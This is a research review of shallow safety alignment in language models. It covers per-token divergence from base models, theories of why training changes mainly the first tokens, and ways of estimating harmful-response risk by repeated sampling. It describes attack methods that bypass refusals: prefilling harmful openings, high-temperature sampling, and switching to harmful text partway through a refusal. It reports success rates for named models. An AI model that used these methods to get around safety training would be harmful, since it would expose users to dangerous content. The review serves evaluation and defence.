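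For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence was about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The early value is close to the 1.99 in the earlier example of a refusal's first token. Once a harmful answer is well under way, the aligned model therefore predicts the next token much as the base model does.

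In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same weights but only one instructed to respond safely. On 500 harmful examples, the divergence between the copies peaked within the first 10 tokens of the response and decayed after the thirtieth. This pattern resembles the earlier curves, but it shows the effect of an instruction rather than of training.

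Lyu and colleagues formally define the shape of the curve with two conditions. The aligned model's distribution must be close to that of the safety training data before some position $t_1$, and close to the base model's after some later position $t_2$. They attribute the second condition to weak training signals at later positions. The definition sets no upper limit on $t_2$, so researchers still have to judge how few tokens count as shallow.

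### What the divergence leaves out

KL divergence reflects every change that training made, even those unrelated to safety. Suppose the base model starts a new line at some point with probability 0.9 and the aligned model does so with probability 0.2. If all other tokens are grouped together, the divergence is about 1.36, although only the layout has changed.

A small divergence per token can also have a large effect over a whole response. Suppose that, at each position inside a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.001 probability of switching to a refusal and the aligned model has a 0.05 probability. The divergence is only about 0.15 per token, but over 50 tokens the aligned model would have a 92 percent chance of breaking off the harmful answer, compared with about 5 percent for the base model.

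To find which tokens contribute to the divergence, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favored" tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. Harmful contexts had about 45 of them at the first positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. The analysis compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the aligned version of Llama-3-8B, so some of the difference may come from the change in Llama version rather than from alignment.

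Bach and colleagues interpret base-favored tokens as signs that safety training is incomplete, but the definition cannot establish this because it also includes harmful tokens that training has successfully made less probable. Their second experiment, which lowered the logits of base-favored tokens during decoding in proportion to the gap between the base and aligned models, is more informative. When they fixed a short harmful opening, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued harmfully fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. One possible explanation is that the aligned model still had a slight preference for refusing at later positions, and the penalty made it large enough to affect the output.

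The decline along the response is not specific to harmful text either. Lin and colleagues found that KL divergence also fell along the aligned model's own responses to their 1,000 varied instructions. As the preceding text grows, it increasingly determines what comes next, so any two competent models will tend to agree. This probably explains some of the drop that Qi and colleagues measured. Separating it from the effect of safety training would require the same curve for harmless answers.

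Some newer training methods produce differently shaped curves. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. The trained models' divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data and is very low on general data. This suggests the change is specific to safety requests, but the high divergence may partly reflect the added reasoning text rather than a stronger tendency to stop a harmful answer.

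*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the comparison model. Its method has the model write an assessment and a decision before it answers. The aligned model differs sharply from the base model from the first position onward, but an unaligned model in the same framework differs in the same way, because both postpone the answer while the base model starts it at once. The aligned and unaligned models diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference then gradually disappears. In this design, safety training reaches well past the first few tokens but still changes little after the decision.

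### Prefilling as a diagnostic

The KL curve shows that the two models' predictions become similar, and prefilling tests what the aligned model then does. Qi and colleagues started the response with the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer, let the aligned model continue, and had the result judged as usual. If safety training had changed the whole response, the model would often switch to a refusal, and the harmful-response rate would stay low as $k$ grows.

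The rate rose quickly from near zero to over half. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1 percent with 5 fixed tokens, 51.5 percent with 10, 56.1 percent with 20 and 57.0 percent with 40. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, which is consistent with a KL divergence that is high at the start and low afterwards. Qi and colleagues lowered these rates by further training the model on examples that return to a refusal.

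The rate of harmful responses levels off, and even with 40 tokens fixed, the judge did not score the response as harmful for 43 percent of the requests. Some of these responses may have returned to a refusal, while others may have been too vague or incoherent for the top score. Without the same test on the base model, the result does not show how much of the 43 percent comes from safety training.

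Prefilling measures the probability of a harmful continuation given a particular opening, so it does not estimate the query risk. An opening that the aligned model produces once in a million samples adds at most one in a million to that risk, however often a harmful continuation follows. To estimate the total, researchers need to know how often the model does not refuse when nothing is prefilled. Qi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which random sampling with varied decoding settings was often sufficient to produce a harmful response.

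Newer models have shown the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer fixed openings on models from several developers. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, fixing 25 tokens lowered the refusal rates of many models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, from about 100 percent to below 10 percent. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25 percent at 100 tokens. With 500 tokens fixed, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused at most 1.3 percent of the requests in each of four test sets.

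These refusal rates cannot be converted into harmful-response rates. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have missed a later refusal, an unusually worded one or a harmless change of subject. Their results show that the usual refusals disappear once a harmful answer has begun, but not how harmful the continuations were.

### What alignment adds beyond token choice

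If alignment mostly changes which tokens a model prefers, changing only the model's last layer should reproduce much of alignment's effect. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without changing how it processes the text. Deep knowledge covers the relationships between tokens and what the model infers from them.

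Chen and colleagues kept all the base model's earlier layers (the transformer layers) fixed, so its internal state $h_{\mathrm{base}}$ stayed the same for any given text. They added an adjustment $\Delta W$ to the matrix of its last layer, $W_{\mathrm{base}}$, so that the logits became

$$z = (W_{\mathrm{base}} + \Delta W)\, h_{\mathrm{base}}$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to minimise the KL divergence between the aligned model's next-token distribution and the adjusted base model's. They used the aligned model's outputs as the only training signal, to keep knowledge from other sources out of the adjustment.

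The table compares the base model, the adjusted base model and the aligned model, in that order. The first column of results gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that received a harmful response. The other two give accuracy on school mathematics problems and the percentage of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a factual test.

| Model | Harmful responses | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
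|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66 / 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80 / 0 / 0 | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 / 12 / 6 | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 29 / 0 / 0 | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

The new last layer reproduced the full drop in harmful responses on the Llama-2 and Qwen models and most of it on Mistral. It reproduced only part of the gains in mathematics. For the two Llama-2 models, Chen and colleagues calculate that the adjustment recovered 58 percent of the improvement in mathematics from alignment and 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness.

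The size of the remaining gap also depends on token position. On 100 test samples, the base and aligned Llama-2 models differed most over roughly the first 10 tokens, where the adjustment brought the KL divergence close to zero. The adjustment was less successful later in the response, where the models originally differed less, but more of the difference depended on changes inside the transformer layers.

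Worked examples suggest what those changes contribute. In one problem, the adjusted model copied the aligned model's step-by-step style and found the correct cost of three kinds of pastry, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The aligned model correctly got 694. In another problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The adjusted model overlooked "three times a week" and answered 180 metres instead of 540. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves a model's ability to reason and to combine information from different parts of the text. They add that the non-superficial part of alignment remains poorly understood.

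A second experiment suggests that the safety part of the change is simple enough to transfer between models. Using Llama-2-7B and its aligned version, Chen and colleagues trained a linear formula that takes the base model's highest logits and predicts how alignment changes the logits. When they applied the formula to Llama-2-13B, the harmful-response rate fell from 80 to 0 percent. They also used it to repair an aligned model that had lost its refusals through further fine-tuning. That model's harmful-response rate fell from 96 to 8 percent, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by only one percentage point.

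Even if alignment is superficial, not every assistant-like style is safe. In the same tests, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instruction examples, raised its harmful-response rate from 66 to 84 percent. A prompt with a few sample responses, which Lin and colleagues wrote to include safety disclaimers, lowered the base model's rate to 7 percent without any training. The style has to include refusing, which the base model could already do when the context called for it.

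"Superficial" also describes where training changed the model, but that change may still depend on the base model's deeper representations. A new last layer can use any information that is easy to read from the base model's internal state. If pretraining has already taught the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, a small adjustment could connect that difference to a refusal.

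The safety result is narrow. Chen and colleagues tested only 100 requests, which came from the same set as the training requests but did not overlap with them. They also used greedy decoding, so the adjusted and aligned models could still differ under sampling.

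## Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Aligned models differ from their base models mostly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, even though the objectives used in safety training have no term for token position. Supervised fine-tuning scores every token of an example refusal, and RLHF scores the whole response. Researchers have offered three explanations: the training examples and sampled responses have gaps, base models already continue a refusal confidently, and training signals are weak at later positions.

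### Missing examples and missing samples

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to what the model is trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates responses written by people, who do not naturally begin a response with harmful instructions and then refuse. The model therefore does not learn from these data how to stop a harmful answer once it has begun.

RLHF does not fill this gap, because it scores only responses the model generates, and a model that opens with refusals almost never begins a harmful answer. In the earlier example with three openings, raising the refusal's logit cut the share of samples with a compliant opening from 91 to 0.34 percent. That removed over 99 percent of the samples from which the model could have learned to stop partway through a harmful answer.

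Qi and colleagues inferred this account from finished models and did not track safety training. Lyu and colleagues tested the part about training examples more directly. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, with the same loss function and the same 256 harmful requests. One version learned from ordinary refusals, and the other from refusals that followed the beginning of a harmful answer. When the researchers started the response with the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the first version continued without refusing on 75.3 percent of test requests and the second on 3.8 percent. A model can therefore learn to refuse at later positions if its training examples include refusals there, and adding more ordinary refusals is a poor substitute for such examples.

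Missing examples cannot fully explain why DPO concentrates on the first tokens, because DPO trains on harmful answers as the rejected responses. The differences between the preferred and rejected responses may matter more. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the signal distinguishing preferred responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. This finding concerns preference data in general, so it supports this explanation of refusal training only indirectly.

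### Where a penalty on harm can act

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical form to the argument about rewards. Each complete response $y$ has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{base}})$$

where $P$ is the model's distribution over responses and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the harm penalty. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens, averaged over the model's own continuations. Each new token changes this expectation, and given the earlier text these changes average to zero. Young uses this property to show that position $t$ contributes the following term to the gradient of expected harm:

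$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the covariance is over the possible next tokens. If every next token leads to the same expected harm, the term is zero. If the first $k$ tokens determine whether a response is harmful, every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon.

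Harm is rarely settled so sharply, so Young also defines a position's harm information as the average variance of $h_t$ given the earlier tokens. Harm information summed over all positions equals the total variance of the harm score, and a position with little harm information can contribute only a small gradient.

For example, suppose a model opens with a refusal 30 percent of the time, and these responses are always harmless. The rest of the time it begins an answer, and 90 percent of these responses are harmful. If harm is scored as 0 or 1, its total variance is 0.233. The opening accounts for 0.170 of this, or 73 percent, and all later tokens account for the remaining 0.063. If training raises the probability of a refusal opening to 99.66 percent, the later tokens account for only 0.0003.

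Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimum of the standard objective, so better optimisation would not make alignment deeper. This conclusion depends on a short harm horizon. In the same example, a model that has begun to comply still has a 10 percent chance of ending harmlessly. The formula for the optimum of RLHF, with $\lambda$ set to 8 and harm as a negative reward, raises that chance to 99.7 percent. A model at this optimum would usually recover from a harmful opening, so shallow alignment would mean that training had stopped short of the optimum. The missing samples that Qi and colleagues describe would have this effect. Stopping short would lower the objective only slightly, because the model almost never begins to comply.

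Real models seem closer to this second case. In the prefilling test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, even fixing the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer did not fully determine whether the model would complete it.

The model's predictions at a position can also change even when that position contributes nothing to an update. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so an update driven by the first token can change the prediction at the fiftieth.

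### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues look for the cause in the base model. Once a refusal or a harmful answer has begun, a base model predicts its next tokens with much more confidence than it predicted the first ones. They call the ideal form of this tendency autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of requests $x$ and responses $y$ if, for every pair and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

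$$p_{\mathrm{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

After $t_c$, the base model assigns nearly all probability to a single next token at each step. Computer code comes close to meeting this condition because its syntax leaves few choices. Real responses are finite, so any model meets the condition if $t_c$ may lie at the end of the response, and the condition is informative only when $t_c$ is small.

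The proof starts with the softmax. Its Jacobian $A$ is the table of derivatives of each probability with respect to each logit. If one token has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the sum of the squared entries satisfies

$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 < 2\epsilon$$

When a softmax puts nearly all its probability on one token, small changes to the logits have little effect on the probabilities. With two tokens at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, adding 0.1 to the less likely token's logit raises its probability by about 0.001. If both tokens start at 0.5, adding 0.1 to one token's logit raises its probability by about 0.025.

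Training changes probabilities only through the logits. If a constant $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits, the gradient of each late next-token distribution is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The loss in supervised fine-tuning takes the logarithm of the target token's probability, which divides this by at least $1 - \epsilon$. For a refusal of $T$ tokens, all positions after $t_c$ together contribute at most

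$$(T - t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The DPO gradient contains the same kind of terms for both the refusal and the harmful answer, so a similar limit applies. The first update therefore changes late positions only slightly. The model remains confident at those positions, though a little less than before, so the same reasoning applies to the next update.

The resulting gradient-concentration theorem states that, if the base model is nearly certain of later tokens and training does not move the weights too far, the aligned model's predictions at those positions stay close to the base model's:

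$$\|p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) - p_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| \le \varepsilon_2 \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Here $\varepsilon_2$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. For $K$ steps of size $\eta$, with no gradient larger than $G$, the limit on training is

$$\eta K G \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon + \varepsilon_2} - \sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how smoothly the network responds to changes in its weights. The left side is the greatest distance the weights can travel.

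The theorem also covers harmful answers, even when training uses only refusals. If the base model is nearly certain how a harmful answer continues, a small change in the weights barely alters that prediction. This would explain why prefilling works. However, the theorem limits only the change at late positions. Lyu and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the same training changes the opening tokens enough to produce refusals.

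### Measured probabilities near 0.5

Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the probability of the actual next token is close to 1 at every late position. They checked this assumption with the measurement on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier. After its early rise, the average probability settled near 0.5 for both refusals and harmful answers, so they describe the measurement as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. They argue that 0.5 is high for one exact token in ordinary prose, where many wordings have the same meaning.

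The theorem does not account for equivalent wordings. If a token has a probability of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is also 0.5 and the limit on the Jacobian is $\|A\|_F^2 < 1$. Every softmax satisfies this, however uncertain its prediction, so the limit no longer distinguishes late positions from early ones. The theorem also allows less training. With a tolerance of 0.05, the weights can move only about a quarter as far when $\epsilon$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.01.

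Long refusals are a further difficulty because the limit on the late gradient grows with the number of late tokens. Qi and colleagues cite a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even with $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and $t_c$ = 5, the theorem allows the 320 late tokens together to contribute up to about $46C$, while the first five tokens can contribute at most about $7C$.

That limit can be tightened for supervised fine-tuning. In Ren and Sutherland's update rule, each logit changes in proportion to the gap between its token's probability and the target value. A target token with a probability above $1 - \epsilon$ therefore contributes at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon C$, which lowers the total for the 320 late tokens to about $4.5C$. But at the measured probability of 0.5, each late token can produce an update roughly half as large as that from a token to which the base model assigns a very low probability,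 and a long refusal has far more late tokens than early ones.

The theorem therefore does not explain shallow alignment at the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured. A weaker version of their idea is still plausible. Once a refusal has begun, a base model may put nearly all its probability on continuing it but spread that probability over many wordings. Late tokens would then still produce sizeable gradients, but these would mostly change the model's phrasing, and only gradients from the opening would change whether it refuses. This version fits the experiment with fixed refusal openings, in which base models rarely gave a harmful answer after the longer openings.

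### Incomplete learning

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, posted November 2025, published at AAAI 2026) argues that safety training starts to change the whole response but does not finish. According to the paper, later tokens depend on longer contexts, so their gradients weaken as they pass through the network. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive training signals from many parts of the loss.

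They define the strength of the signal at position $t$ as the size of the gradient of that token's log-probability:

$$\mathrm{GradMag}(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\|_2$$

They report no measured values for it, so the account's central claim remains untested. Qi and colleagues made the closest measurement. They recorded the gradient at each token position while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, which removed its refusals. The first few tokens had the highest loss and by far the largest gradients. This pattern would also be expected if gradients are larger for less probable tokens, because an aligned model assigns low probability to the start of a harmful answer but can predict the rest fairly well. The pattern may differ when a model first learns to refuse.

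The argument about long contexts also conflicts with the results of pretraining. Pretraining uses the same next-token loss, yet base models predict the later tokens of a response better than the first ones. If the loss generally trained later positions poorly, base models would more likely predict the later tokens worse.

Bach and colleagues use base-favored tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does, to find positions where learning is incomplete. This sign is unreliable because a harmful token that training has successfully made less probable also counts as base-favored. They also interpret these tokens as signs of a conflict between the two models at early positions but of insufficient training at later ones.

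To complete the training, the researchers penalised the 100 tokens the base model favours most at each position in harmful contexts. The model also learned from a teacher whose logits exaggerate the difference between the aligned and base models by 20 percent. They tested the trained model on 384 AdvBench requests, each with a harmful opening to the response already fixed, and human evaluators judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses judged harmful.

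| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

MMLU scores changed by less than one percentage point. More of Qwen3-8B's responses included reasoning about safety, and the number that also ended safely rose from 9 to 196.

These improvements are large, but they do not confirm the explanation. The exaggerating teacher alone would increase the difference from the base model at every position. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues' recovery examples lowered the rate to 0.8 percent without using base-favored tokens. Bach and colleagues also report in their preprint that base-favored tokens became more frequent after the new training in all four models, and they interpret this as proof that the penalty works as designed. But if these tokens were a sign of incomplete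 learning, successful training should have made them rarer.

### Position or decision

If the training signal weakened with distance from the start of a response, training would change the first tokens most, whatever they said. *ShallowDefend* separates the effects of position and content because the aligned and unaligned versions of the model differ most around a written decision that comes well after the first tokens. Overwriting that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. This fits Young's prediction that training acts where the text determines harm, and it counts against an explanation based on position alone.

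The evidence comes from a single design built around an explicit decision. The paper reports that training also made the reply that follows the decision more robust. In an ordinary refusal, the decision occurs in the first tokens, which may be why early research described the pattern by token position.

### Refusals already under way

"Depth" is the number of tokens, counted from the start of a response, that safety training has changed. Lyu and colleagues found that models can be made to switch to harmful text partway through a refusal. Harmful-response rates were above 75 percent for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 model. Protecting a longer stretch at the start would not necessarily prevent this, because these responses began safely.

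Lyu and colleagues therefore propose a measure that applies to any partial response. For the text so far, $s$, a harmful continuation $h$ and a refusal $r$, it is

$$\Phi(s) = \log p(h \mid s) - \log p(r \mid s)$$

A positive $\Phi$ means that the model assigns a higher probability to the harmful continuation than to the refusal. In a shallowly aligned model, $\Phi$ is negative at the start of a response and becomes positive after a harmful opening. Lyu and colleagues argue that training should teach a model to return to a refusal wherever harmful text appears, instead of only protecting more of the opening tokens.

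Their theorem does not predict the finding, because autoregressive consistency concerns unbroken refusals and unbroken harmful answers, not what a model does after a mixture of the two. One could equally expect a long refusal to keep the model refusing. The result suggests that recent text can outweigh the earlier refusal, but the theory would need a separate assumption to account for this.

Young's theorem is compatible with the finding because the harm horizon depends on responses the model generates itself. A refusal opening can determine the outcome of nearly all those responses without determining what the model does after text it would almost never write. Training that samples only the model's own responses would rarely include such text, so it would do little to correct what the model does after it.

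The reported rates may be too high, because Lyu and colleagues counted a response as harmful if its next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Souly and colleagues had found that this kind of scoring greatly overstates harmfulness. As with prefilling, the rates also depend on text that someone else placed in the response, so they are not estimates of the query risk.

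## What repeated sampling finds that one greedy answer misses

Evaluators can estimate query risk without fixing any part of the response. They send the model the same request many times and count the harmful responses. For a request $x$, the query risk is

$$q(x) = P_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x, y) = 1\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's distribution over responses under the chosen decoding settings, and $h$ is a judge that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other.

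If each sample has probability $q$ of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in $n$ independent samples is $1 - (1 - q)^n$. When $q$ is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 samples give a 63 percent chance. A batch this size contains one harmful response on average, but 37 percent of batches contain none. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 samples. Angell and colleagues consider a million requests a day, each with a risk of one in a million, and approximate the probability of a harmful response that day as 1, though it is actually about 0.63.

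### 10,000 responses to each request

In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Angell and colleagues tested five models, four from 2024 and one, Olmo-3-7B, from 2025. They sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of the 313 unmodified StrongREJECT requests, and also generated one greedy response to each. The table gives the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful response.

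| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the greedy test found harmful responses to 5 of the 313 requests, while repeated sampling found them for at least 200. A request counts if even one response in 10,000 is harmful, so the last column shows how many requests carry some measurable risk but not how large that risk is.

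The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, Llama gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but with more samples it gave harmful responses to more requests than Qwen.

Which of two models looks safer can change with the number of samples when one has a small risk on many requests and the other has a larger risk on fewer. Suppose each response sampled from model A has a 0.0005 chance of being harmful on 80 percent of requests, each response from model B has a 0.05 chance on 50 percent of requests, and neither model has any risk on the rest. With 10 samples per request, about 0.4 percent of requests to A and 20 percent of requests to B would get at least one harmful response. With 10,000 samples, the shares would be about 79 and 50 percent. Which model is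 safer in practice depends partly on how often users can repeat a request.

### How much judge errors could matter

False positives also accumulate over 10,000 samples. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one response to 63 percent of requests even for a model that never gives a harmful response. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models make mistakes, but they do not measure their judge's false-positive rate.

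The Olmo-3-7B results limit how high the judge's false-positive rate could be. For 82.1 percent of requests, the judge found nothing harmful in 10,000 responses. If errors were equally likely on every response, the rate could be at most about 1 in 50,000. Errors at that rate would flag at most 17.9 percent of any model's requests. They could account for the whole Olmo result and much of the Phi-4 result, but not for the 74.0 percent of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B.

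This reasoning assumes that the judge makes errors equally often on every model's responses, which may not be true. *The Instability of Safety* compared a judge's labels for identical responses and found that they differed in 0.44 percent of pairs from Llama-3.1-8B and 3.61 percent of pairs from Qwen2.5-7B. These rates do not apply to the StrongREJECT judge, because the paper's judge was a different model, chose among three labels and probably added some randomness, but they show that a judge's reliability can vary with the model under test.

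Small comparisons with human ratings cannot reliably detect errors this rare. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, people checked 50 responses and agreed with a panel of judge models on all 25 that the panel had labelled non-refusals. Even if 5 percent of such labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no errors 28 percent of the time. When a request has only a few flagged responses, evaluators could instead read all of them.

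### The effect of temperature

Query risk depends on the decoding settings as well as the weights. In December 2025, *The Instability of Safety* reported tests of four models on 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and a request counted as flipped if its five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label. The share of flipped requests rose with temperature, but by different amounts across the models. Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, it rose from 5.1 to 23.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 4.9 to 12.6 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

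Even at temperature 0, which should always produce the same response, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical text for all five seeds on only 17.6 percent of requests. The study suggests that small numerical differences in how graphics processors handle batches of requests cause this variation. A greedy test can therefore give slightly different results when repeated.

A flip does not always involve a harmful response. Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance, and counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the average share of requests that flipped anywhere across the 20 combinations of seed and temperature from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Many of the unstable requests were for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that the model should refuse. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of responses, perhaps because the text was less coherent.

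The study recommends at least three samples per request, and more at higher temperatures, because one response often differs from the majority. At temperature 1, a single response from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority label of its five responses on 90.3 percent of requests. But a majority label can hide rare harmful answers. If 2 of 20 responses comply, the majority label is still a refusal, although the estimated compliance rate is 10 percent. The study would also miss most harmful answers that occur at a rate of one in 1,000 or less, because it sampled only 20 responses per request.

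*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, from July 2026, measured the effect of temperature on newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. It used 2,650 requests: 1,300 that called for a refusal and 1,350 that called for an answer. For each request that a model refused under greedy decoding, the researchers drew ten samples. The table gives the percentage of these refused requests for which at least one sample was a coherent response other than a refusal. The last column shows the effect of the paper's proposed safeguard.

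| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

These percentages include every coherent response other than a refusal, whether or not it was harmful. Some greedy refusals were mistakes because the request was harmless, and in those cases a sampled answer could be an improvement.

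Temperature has this effect partly because some sampled responses don't start with the usual refusal. For requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43 percent of samples at temperature 2 differed from the greedy response within the first four tokens. About half of those still refused with different wording, while the rest no longer matched any known refusal opening.

### How refusal-gated decoding works

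The gate returns the model's greedy response if it is a refusal and samples only if it is not. To check, it compares the greedy text with a list of refusal openings after each token. The list combines common openings with others the researchers collected from the same model's refusals. As soon as the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the system discards it and samples a new response to the original request.

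The check takes little time because most answers stop matching the list within a few tokens. At the median, it added 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the response time for requests that the model did not refuse. Decoding a complete greedy response before sampling nearly doubled the response time. The gate does not alter the distribution of sampled responses because the system discards the greedy text before it samples.

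At temperature 2, 98.3 percent of greedy refusals remained coherent refusals with the gate, compared with 91.9 percent without it, averaged over seven models and three test sets. The remaining failures occurred when a refusal began with wording not on the list. The gate missed 20.3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, and about a fifth of the responses sampled in those cases were not refusals, so the overall failure rate was 4.3 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate missed 2.5 percent, and the overall failure rate was 1.1 percent.

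When the gate detects a refusal, repeating the request produces the same refusal, apart from small numerical differences. This reduces the query risk for that request to nearly zero, but only while the provider controls decoding, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the gate. The gate also does not help when the greedy response is harmful.

The researchers then sampled responses to requests that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, the judges labelled only 0.72 to 1.40 percent of the sampled responses as harmful, depending on the model. The rate is low partly because many of these requests were harmless to begin with. If every request had a 1 percent risk per sample, 100 samples for one request would include at least one harmful response 63 percent of the time. The average rate does not show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated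 in a few requests.

### What a limited number of samples can establish

An evaluator who finds no harmful response still needs to know how large the query risk could be. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate an upper limit that requires no assumptions about the shape of the model's distribution. If $s$ of $n$ samples are harmful, then with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$,

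$$q \le B(1-\alpha;\ s+1,\ n-s)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. When no sample is harmful, the limit simplifies to $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$.

At 95 percent confidence, one harmless sample shows only that the query risk is below 0.95. A hundred harmless samples lower the limit to 0.03, and 10,000 lower it to 0.0003. A greedy response does not count even as one sample, because greedy decoding does not draw at random. The 95 percent confidence applies to each request separately, so in a test of 313 requests, up to 16 of the limits could be expected to be too low by chance.

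Scholten and colleagues also give a limit for judges that return a graded score between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the chance that a response scores above a threshold $t$ is at most

$$1 - F_n(t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $F_n(t)$ is the share of samples that score $t$ or less. This limit holds for all thresholds at once, but it is much weaker for rare events. With 10,000 samples, the last term alone is 0.012. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take about 150 million samples, whereas the limit for yes-or-no verdicts gets that low with about 30,000 harmless ones. An evaluator interested in rare harm is therefore better off choosing a threshold in advance and counting the responses above it.

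Scholten and colleagues propose a measure for use during development, when evaluators may not need a guarantee. It adds twice the standard deviation of the response scores to their average. If every response scores 0.01, the result is 0.01. If one response in 100 scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is still 0.01, but the result is about 0.21. The measure therefore helps evaluators notice rare but serious responses that they could miss by looking only at the average.

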